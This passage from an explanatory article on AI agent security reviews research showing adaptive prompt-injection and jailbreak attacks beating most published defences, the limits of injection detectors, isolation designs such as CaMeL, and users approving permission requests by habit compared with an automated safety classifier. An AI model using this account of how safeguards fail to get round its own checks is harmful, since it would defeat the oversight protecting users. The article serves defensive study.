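Published defences often fail once attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one model trained to resist injections, the reported success rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people beat every defence they were given.

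These tests were demanding because the attackers had ample computing power and some could see a detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending email normally can't. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as part of a wider defence. Willison calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade, because an attacker can keep trying until one attack succeeds. Both views are reasonable, but for different threats. A detector can block most of the crude injections in mass phishing, but it is a poor reason to give the agent access to a bank account.

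The 12 defences relied on special prompts, training, filters or hidden tests of the model's behaviour. None of them isolated the choice of actions from untrusted text, so the results don't show that isolation fails. Five of the paper's authors had helped design CaMeL. An attacker can't give a quarantined model a tool it doesn't have by rewording an injection, but an adaptive attacker can still look for software bugs or, as Foerster and colleagues did, supply false information.

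### People who approve by habit

Human approval is the usual fallback when an agent needs all three powers, but people may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users approve them carelessly.

In a controlled study, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

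Human review would have added very little to the classifier in this study. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. But the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and wants people to use it with fewer interruptions.

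Replacing people with a classifier brings back the problem of adaptive attackers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic used some of the results to improve it, and the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent evidence that it stops injections. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

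Asking people less often, about larger decisions, may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect dislike of an approach rather than security concerns, but they suggest that people read the plans. CaMeL and similar designs produce a complete plan before they read any untrusted text, so an owner could review it once at the start. The owner would still need to check details that come from outside, such as the account number on an invoice, just before the agent pays it.
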